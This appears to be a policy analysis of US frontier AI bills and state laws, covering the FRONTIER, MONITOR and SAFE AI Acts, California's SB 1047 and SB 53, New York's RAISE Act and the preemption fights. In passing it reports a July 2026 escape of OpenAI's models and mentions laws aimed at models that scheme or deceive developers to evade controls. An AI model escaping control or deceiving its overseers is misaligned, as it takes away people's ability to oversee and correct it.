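The incident clearly did prompt other bills. On the same day as the FRONTIER Act, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to shut them down. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents it as a response to the attack. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited Hugging Face when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. It would have federal standards experts write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents.

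Lieu's bill shows why a shared author is weak evidence that a report led to a bill. Lieu co-chaired the House task force, but its report didn't recommend the kill switch his bill proposes, even though a kill switch is one of the clearest measures against loss of control. The immediate reason for the bill was an attack eighteen months after the report.

After Jacob Coxon warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and 107 House Democrats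 asked him to cancel a recess so the House could vote on safeguards.

These warnings came too late to influence the FRONTIER Act, but they help explain the bills that followed. On 13 September, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that "we must heed their call". He introduced a licensing bill less than three months later. Earlier, in July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the government to support work on ways to slow automated AI research deliberately. Rep. Whitesides's office says that the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to their statement. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their own successors.

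Public opinion made a bipartisan bill safer to sponsor. In a survey from earlier in 2026 that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But public opinion can't explain the bill's 72-hour reporting rule, or why the bill concentrates on catastrophes when voters also worry about jobs and data centers.

The evidence suggests that the House report had little influence on the FRONTIER Act's main duties. It may have had a more lasting effect on the task force's members. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who served on the task force, cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, while two other former members, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, are behind a stricter rival bill. Ten months of briefings on AI presumably helped all three write their bills.

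### What followed in the Senate

The 2024 framework on extreme risks from Mitt Romney and his colleagues is the clearest case of a report influencing a bill in the Senate, though one of the least successful. The bill had the same main authors and ideas as the framework, but it was introduced in December 2024, with only days left in that Congress. It died when the session ended, and Romney retired.

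Some of the framework's features reappear in the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and also puts a new office in the Commerce Department. The threshold is older than the framework, however, so the similarity does not show that the bill drew on the framework.

In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, which would assign testing to the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the department would have 90 days to start standardized and sometimes classified evaluations. These would estimate the likelihood of loss of control, a foreign adversary using a model as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior". The bill again covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its text on Congress.wiki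 counts releasing a model openly as deployment, so developers of open models would not be exempt.

This bill resembles the roadmap in one respect, since the roadmap called for funding model evaluation at the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department. But the bill more likely grew out of the framework for licensing advanced AI that Hawley and Blumenthal published in September 2023, eight months before the roadmap.

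The 2026 effort by Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has the same difficulty. They worked with John Thune, the majority leader, on what WLRN calls a revived AI safety bill. Thune and Klobuchar had introduced an AI accountability bill in November 2023, so this work also predates the roadmap. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week, probably the same one. Having the majority leader as a sponsor should have secured floor time, but senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

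Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework on 7 October. Under it, federal experts would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release. Cantwell also wanted a hotline to China for serious AI incidents. The framework is closer to the 2024 roadmap than to a bill, but it is much better placed to lead to legislation than the roadmap was, because Democrats won the Senate a month later and Cantwell could become chair of the committee that would handle the legislation.

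### The bills of December 2026

By 4 December there were three serious frontier AI bills, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a major change from the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

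| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Schiff, a Democrat | Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main control on release | The government can block a dangerous model | Every advanced model needs approval | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |

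The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. It has also lost its most important Republican supporter, Obernolte, who has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan is still talking to him. The strongest link between the House report and federal legislation is therefore weaker than it was in July.

Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the original bill and a December floor vote on a package that might include it. It is unclear whether the hearing took place. Hashim and colleagues mention neither a hearing nor a vote in their account of the bills.

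**The MONITOR Act**, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to a release on Targeted News Service, would set up a full licensing system. It comes closest to what Romney and the other three senators proposed in 2024. It is also close to what the executive branch already does informally, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law. In October, Schiff argued that companies face too much competitive pressure to police themselves (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). Trump prefers voluntary commitments and has described an agreement on AI safety principles as "morally binding".

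**The SAFE AI Act** goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally, and developers would be liable if their models harmed third parties through actions the developers did not intend. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, a danger no earlier bill had addressed so directly.

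In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer gives "recent AI incidents" and "warnings from experts" as reasons to act. Neither Beyer nor Jacobs mentions the report they helped write two years earlier.

The draft's weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's trend continues, the length of tasks AI can handle would grow about 32-fold in that time, and evaluators would need to prepare for systems that did not exist when Congress passed the law. A shorter delay for the testing rules and a longer one for the liability rules might be a reasonable compromise, since CAISI already knows how to test models.

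The executive branch may impose an audit requirement before Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the first audits would not have been due until a year after it became law. The White House deadline is sooner, but a later administration could drop it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

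Each of these bills will expire when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it within a month. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which will be friendlier to them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) counts at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for Democrats. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

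Even with those majorities, a contested bill would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican House members. So far the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor in the House.

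## State laws and the attempts to override them

While Congress was considering bills, three states passed laws on frontier models: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in 2026. All three laws concentrate on catastrophic risk. Members of Congress have copied from them and tried to override them.

### SB 1047 and its opponents in Congress

California's first attempt, SB 1047, came before both of the 2024 reports. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, three months before the Senate roadmap. He argued that Congress was gridlocked on AI and that California had to get ahead of the risks itself.

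The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that came next, describes what SB 1047 would have done. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- secure the model against theft, and be able to shut it down completely, before training it;
- assess before release whether it could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties;
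- withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an outside auditor to check that they had complied.

A new state board would have updated the rules. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train a covered model. If a violation caused harm or put the public in imminent danger, the developer could have owed a penalty of up to 10% of what it spent on computing to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model with a $200 million computing bill, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million.

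In August 2024, eight California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. They argued that the science of testing AI was too young to support the bill's duties, that the bill would hurt open models, and that it focused too much on hypothetical dangers. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed it. Two of the letter's signers, Anna Eshoo and Ami Bera, sat on the House task force, which used similar arguments about evidence and open models four months later. Congress had passed no law of its own on the subject. The signers didn't necessarily oppose all rules, since another of them, Scott Peters, supported the federal draft of June 2026.

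Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee reproduces, he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and thought that acting alone might be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress". Wiener replied that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions while Congress remained paralyzed.

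The objection about size looks weak in hindsight, because the law that Newsom signed exactly a year later also covers only the largest models, and most of its duties apply only to very rich companies. The duties changed much more from the earlier bill than the scope did.

### California's report and SB 53

At the time of the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, to lead a report on how the state should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in its final version on 17 June 2025, took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders can check what they disclose.

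Much like the House task force, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. Bommasani had co-written the 2024 paper on the marginal risk of open models. But the group accepted a wider range of evidence than the House members, who thought only a "clear, demonstrable risk" would justify restricting models. Bommasani and colleagues wanted legislators to consider simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial tests as well as harms already observed. They also recommended policies that would produce more evidence, including disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluations and a system for reporting incidents.

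Wiener's next bill, SB 53, turned some of these policies into duties, whereas the House members had relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The link between report and law is much stronger here than at the federal level. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), credits the experts' report by name in its findings, one of which repeats a principle from the report word for word. The Assembly committee's analysis says the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and quotes the report on one subject after another. Newsom signed SB 53 fifteen weeks after the report came out.

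The experts had advantages over the congressional groups. The governor had asked for their advice, and when they finished, the legislature already had a bill from Wiener that the governor would decide whether to sign. The House task force, by contrast, reported just as its Congress was ending.

SB 53 has two levels of duty. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report when it releases the model, covering basics such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must do more:

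- write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments for each new model;
- send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

The law protects employees who work on critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report serious dangers, but it sets no safety standard. Each company decides which capabilities count as dangerous and how to respond to them, and must then do what it said it would. Bullock points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, can satisfy the law with a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, even though Musk often warns about superintelligence.

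Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, although the experts had called outside evaluation a key instrument. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty per violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the penalty. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

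### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. While the RAISE Act was still a bill, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* described the bill's liability standard as narrower than SB 53's, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. By July 2026, Bullock was describing the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical.

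| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Money threshold | Over $100 million to train | Over $500 million in revenue, for the fuller duties | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Main duties | Safeguards, audits and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish and follow a risk framework | Publish and follow a risk framework |
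| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York puts its Department of Financial Services in charge and lets it write some rules, so the state could demand more detail from companies over time. But Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can oversee California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

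Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is the only one of the three state laws to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Auditors must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but the act does not expressly authorize any agency to define those terms. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock fears that auditors will therefore compete to be as little trouble as possible, with only the distant possibility of a lawsuit to deter them. Virginia instead asked officials to study whether independent verification would work.

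These states had reasons to act besides Congress's inaction. Wiener and Newsom both mentioned federal inaction, but the findings in SB 53 don't. According to the findings, companies had started publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them disclosed enough. California also has its own reason to regulate these companies, since so many of them are based there.

### Did the states borrow from Congress?

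There is little sign that the states used either of the 2024 congressional reports. The findings in SB 53 cite California's report and no federal one. The Assembly committee cites the California experts, the European Union's AI Act and the first *International AI Safety Report* when it explains the bill's treatment of risk, scope and transparency, but not the Senate roadmap or the House report.

In SB 1047, Wiener adopted the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from President Biden's executive order. Neither congressional report included that threshold.

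Most state AI committees were studying other subjects. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up a committee, task force or working group on AI, and that 18 had published a report. Fourteen of those reports date from 2024 or earlier, so they could hardly have drawn on a House report that came out two weeks before the end of 2024.

The state committees recommended teaching people about AI, assessing risks before and after deployment, keeping humans involved in decisions and consulting a wider range of people. Like Congress, they had trouble being specific. Connecticut's group wanted a permanent advisory committee, Georgia's wanted to keep monitoring the law but didn't say which parts needed changing, and Vermont's advised against any new AI regulation at the time. New Jersey's group stressed inclusion, but 19 of its 35 outside participants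 came from industry and three from civic groups.

Migineishvili and colleagues also compared the risks in the state reports with those in 65 research documents.

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
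| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the states, because the research documents come from a collection of works that classify AI risks and so mention more of them. Still, none of the 18 committees mentioned AI systems pursuing their own goals, which is central to most accounts of loss of control. The researchers give 13% for mass harm in their text, but three reports out of 18 is close to 17%, so the table is probably right.

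The frontier laws therefore did not come from the usual state committees. New York had no report in the sample, and California's was a 2023 report on the government's use of generative AI, not the 2025 report behind SB 53. Outside groups, including the youth organization Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic supported it.

### What Congress borrowed from California

Bullock says parts of the June 2026 federal draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were copied "almost verbatim" from SB 53. Comparing the text of SB 53 with the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office supports this.

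| | SB 53 | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The same figures |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 15 days |
| Time to report imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
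| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per day |
| Outside audits | None | Every six months |
| Who receives incident reports | California's emergency office | CAISI, and state attorneys general who ask |
| Expiry | None | Three years |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk", the same phrase used in California's SB 53. The draft's $500 million revenue threshold is further evidence of copying. That figure has no inherent connection to catastrophe, and California's legislators settled on it only in September 2025, to reduce opposition to their bill.

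This also suggests that the House task force deserves less credit for the FRONTIER Act. The act excludes information available "from a source other than a foundation model," and SB 53 contains the same words. Obernolte and Trahan probably took them from California, where legislators were following their own experts, although the exclusion also resembles the task force's idea of marginal risk.

The federal FRONTIER Act drops SB 53's requirement that a loss of control of a model kill or injure someone before it counts as a reportable incident. The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models would not have qualified under that category, because it apparently injured nobody. SB 53 also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A company could have disputed whether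 the escape met those conditions. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline matches those in the RAISE Act and SB 1047.

National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes a similar pattern in privacy law, where states act while Washington debates, and Congress later borrows from the states. On frontier AI, the states have so far influenced the text of federal bills more than the reports Congress requested have.

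### A study that Congress did not wait for

Preemption lets Congress override state laws. A federal law can set a floor, which leaves states free to be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. In its chapter on the subject, the House task force explained these choices and listed benefits and drawbacks of preemption, but did not say whether Congress should use it. The chapter's only recommendation was a study of the AI rules that already applied in each sector.

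Congress does not appear to have commissioned that study. The June 2026 draft would have ordered a GAO report on federal laws that hold back AI, but that report would have covered only the half of the subject that matters less for preemption.

In May 2025, five months after the task force's report asked for a study, the House went ahead without waiting for evidence and passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Obernolte, who had led the task force, supported the moratorium. According to Bullock, it would have spared laws that apply to everyone, such as those on fraud, and replaced the rest with "essentially nothing". Senators changed the provision to pressure states through federal broadband money, but voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

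There was less opposition than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, had negotiated a five-year version of the provision with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican worried about protections for children and musicians. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and once the provision was certain to lose, even Cruz voted to remove it.

House Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, which had carried much other AI legislation. Preemption was much more contentious than provisions such as the Pentagon steering committee, and the leaders left it out of the final text.

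President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order that told federal agencies to identify "onerous" state AI laws, challenge them and consider withholding grants from states that had them. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would leave child safety laws alone. Governors of both parties objected. Florida's Ron DeSantis, a Republican, said that "an executive order can't block states". He was broadly right, because an order can direct federal lawyers and some federal money but cannot repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after the order.

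The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to review state AI laws. The review resembled the study the House members had wanted, but its purpose was to find laws to challenge, not to work out which level of government should handle what. The Justice Department set up a litigation task force in January 2026, but as of about May, National Law Review listed the Commerce review among several steps that remained incomplete.

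In March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework of legislative recommendations, which had no legal force. The administration wanted national uniformity, no new AI regulator and a focus on demonstrable harms, and it opposed state laws that regulate how companies develop models. Much of this would have suited the House task force, but the administration had already decided the question the task force wanted to study.

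### What the June draft would have overridden

Obernolte and Trahan were the first to offer substantial federal safety duties in exchange for preemption. For three years, their draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Development meant a developer's work before deployment, such as choosing training goals, training the model and deciding whether it is safe to release. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced laws that apply to everyone.

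According to Roll Call, Trahan's office listed some of the affected laws, including a California law requiring companies to summarize their training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though the draft's text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could still have helped enforce the federal rules.

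Beyond that list, experts disagreed about what the draft covered. For example, a state might forbid chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. Such a law appears to regulate a product already in use, but if retraining the model is the only reliable way to comply, a company could argue that the law regulates development.

Bullock thinks courts would probably look at a law's effect in this way. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), federal law prevented California from regulating how slaughterhouses treated pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court also struck down the state's ban on selling meat from those pigs, because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses. On similar reasoning, Bullock expects the draft would override parts of Texas's and Colorado's AI laws, and perhaps some state rules on chatbots and children.

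The study from 2024 would have been useful here, because a sector-by-sector list of existing state and federal rules could have shown the sponsors which laws were borderline, so that they could name the ones they meant to override. It could not have told Congress how judges would read "specifically regulating". Bullock suggests something close to naming the laws. He thinks most AI safety groups would support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the three frontier laws with an equivalent federal system.

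### One national rule or many state ones

The case for a national rule is stronger for catastrophic risk than for most other AI subjects. As Obernolte and Trahan wrote in an article that DLA Piper quotes, "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines." An engineered virus that started in Illinois would spread to other states. Federal agencies also have access to classified information, weapons laboratories and far more technical staff than any state can hire.

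Bullock also argues that Congress should start preparing before it is certain that strict rules are necessary. AI could become a serious national security problem within a few years, the federal government would probably have to deal with it, and an agency needs years to build the necessary expertise. The Commerce Department could also set minimum standards for the frameworks that companies publish, which would address vague ones like xAI's.

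These are all good reasons for a federal law, but weaker reasons for one that bars states from setting stricter rules, since CAISI can test a model for dangerous knowledge whether or not its developer also files a report with California.

The usual argument for a ceiling is the cost of complying with many different laws. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that supporters believe one set of standards would help innovation. The number of state AI laws grew from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024, according to Migineishvili and colleagues. This is a real burden for a company that sells hiring software in every state. The frontier laws are a poor example of that burden because they mostly require the same documents and apply in full only to companies that can easily afford lawyers. They could diverge later, particularly if more states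 require audits.

California's emergency office can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. Within the state, SB 53 bars cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Supporters of state action point mainly to Congress's record. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a minimum standard for state laws into "a federal ceiling". He said states had been a backstop while technology bills stalled in Congress for two decades. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it overrides. He welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought states had done far more on child safety.

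States can also revise their laws sooner, which may be their biggest advantage. California's technology department must advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions in SB 53 still fit. Bullock worries less about losing today's three frontier laws than about losing the ones states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the dangers become harder to deny. At the pace of progress METR has measured, three years would be a very long time to freeze state laws unless Congress updated its own rules in the meantime.

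Opponents of overriding stronger state laws are winning for now, since none of the three December 2026 bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would do so. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would preempt only state laws that are less strict, so it would set a minimum standard. If the bill kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, it would override California's 15-day deadline, but states could still require reports within 48 hours.

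A floor seems the better policy while nobody knows how strict the rules should be. But it may lose Republican votes, because Obernolte and others stood to gain preemption in return for accepting duties on developers. Companies may want a federal law more if the states keep legislating. Democrats won six more governorships in November 2026 and took full control of six more state governments. Many of their candidates had promised to act on technology, although they talked more about data centers and surveillance than about catastrophe.
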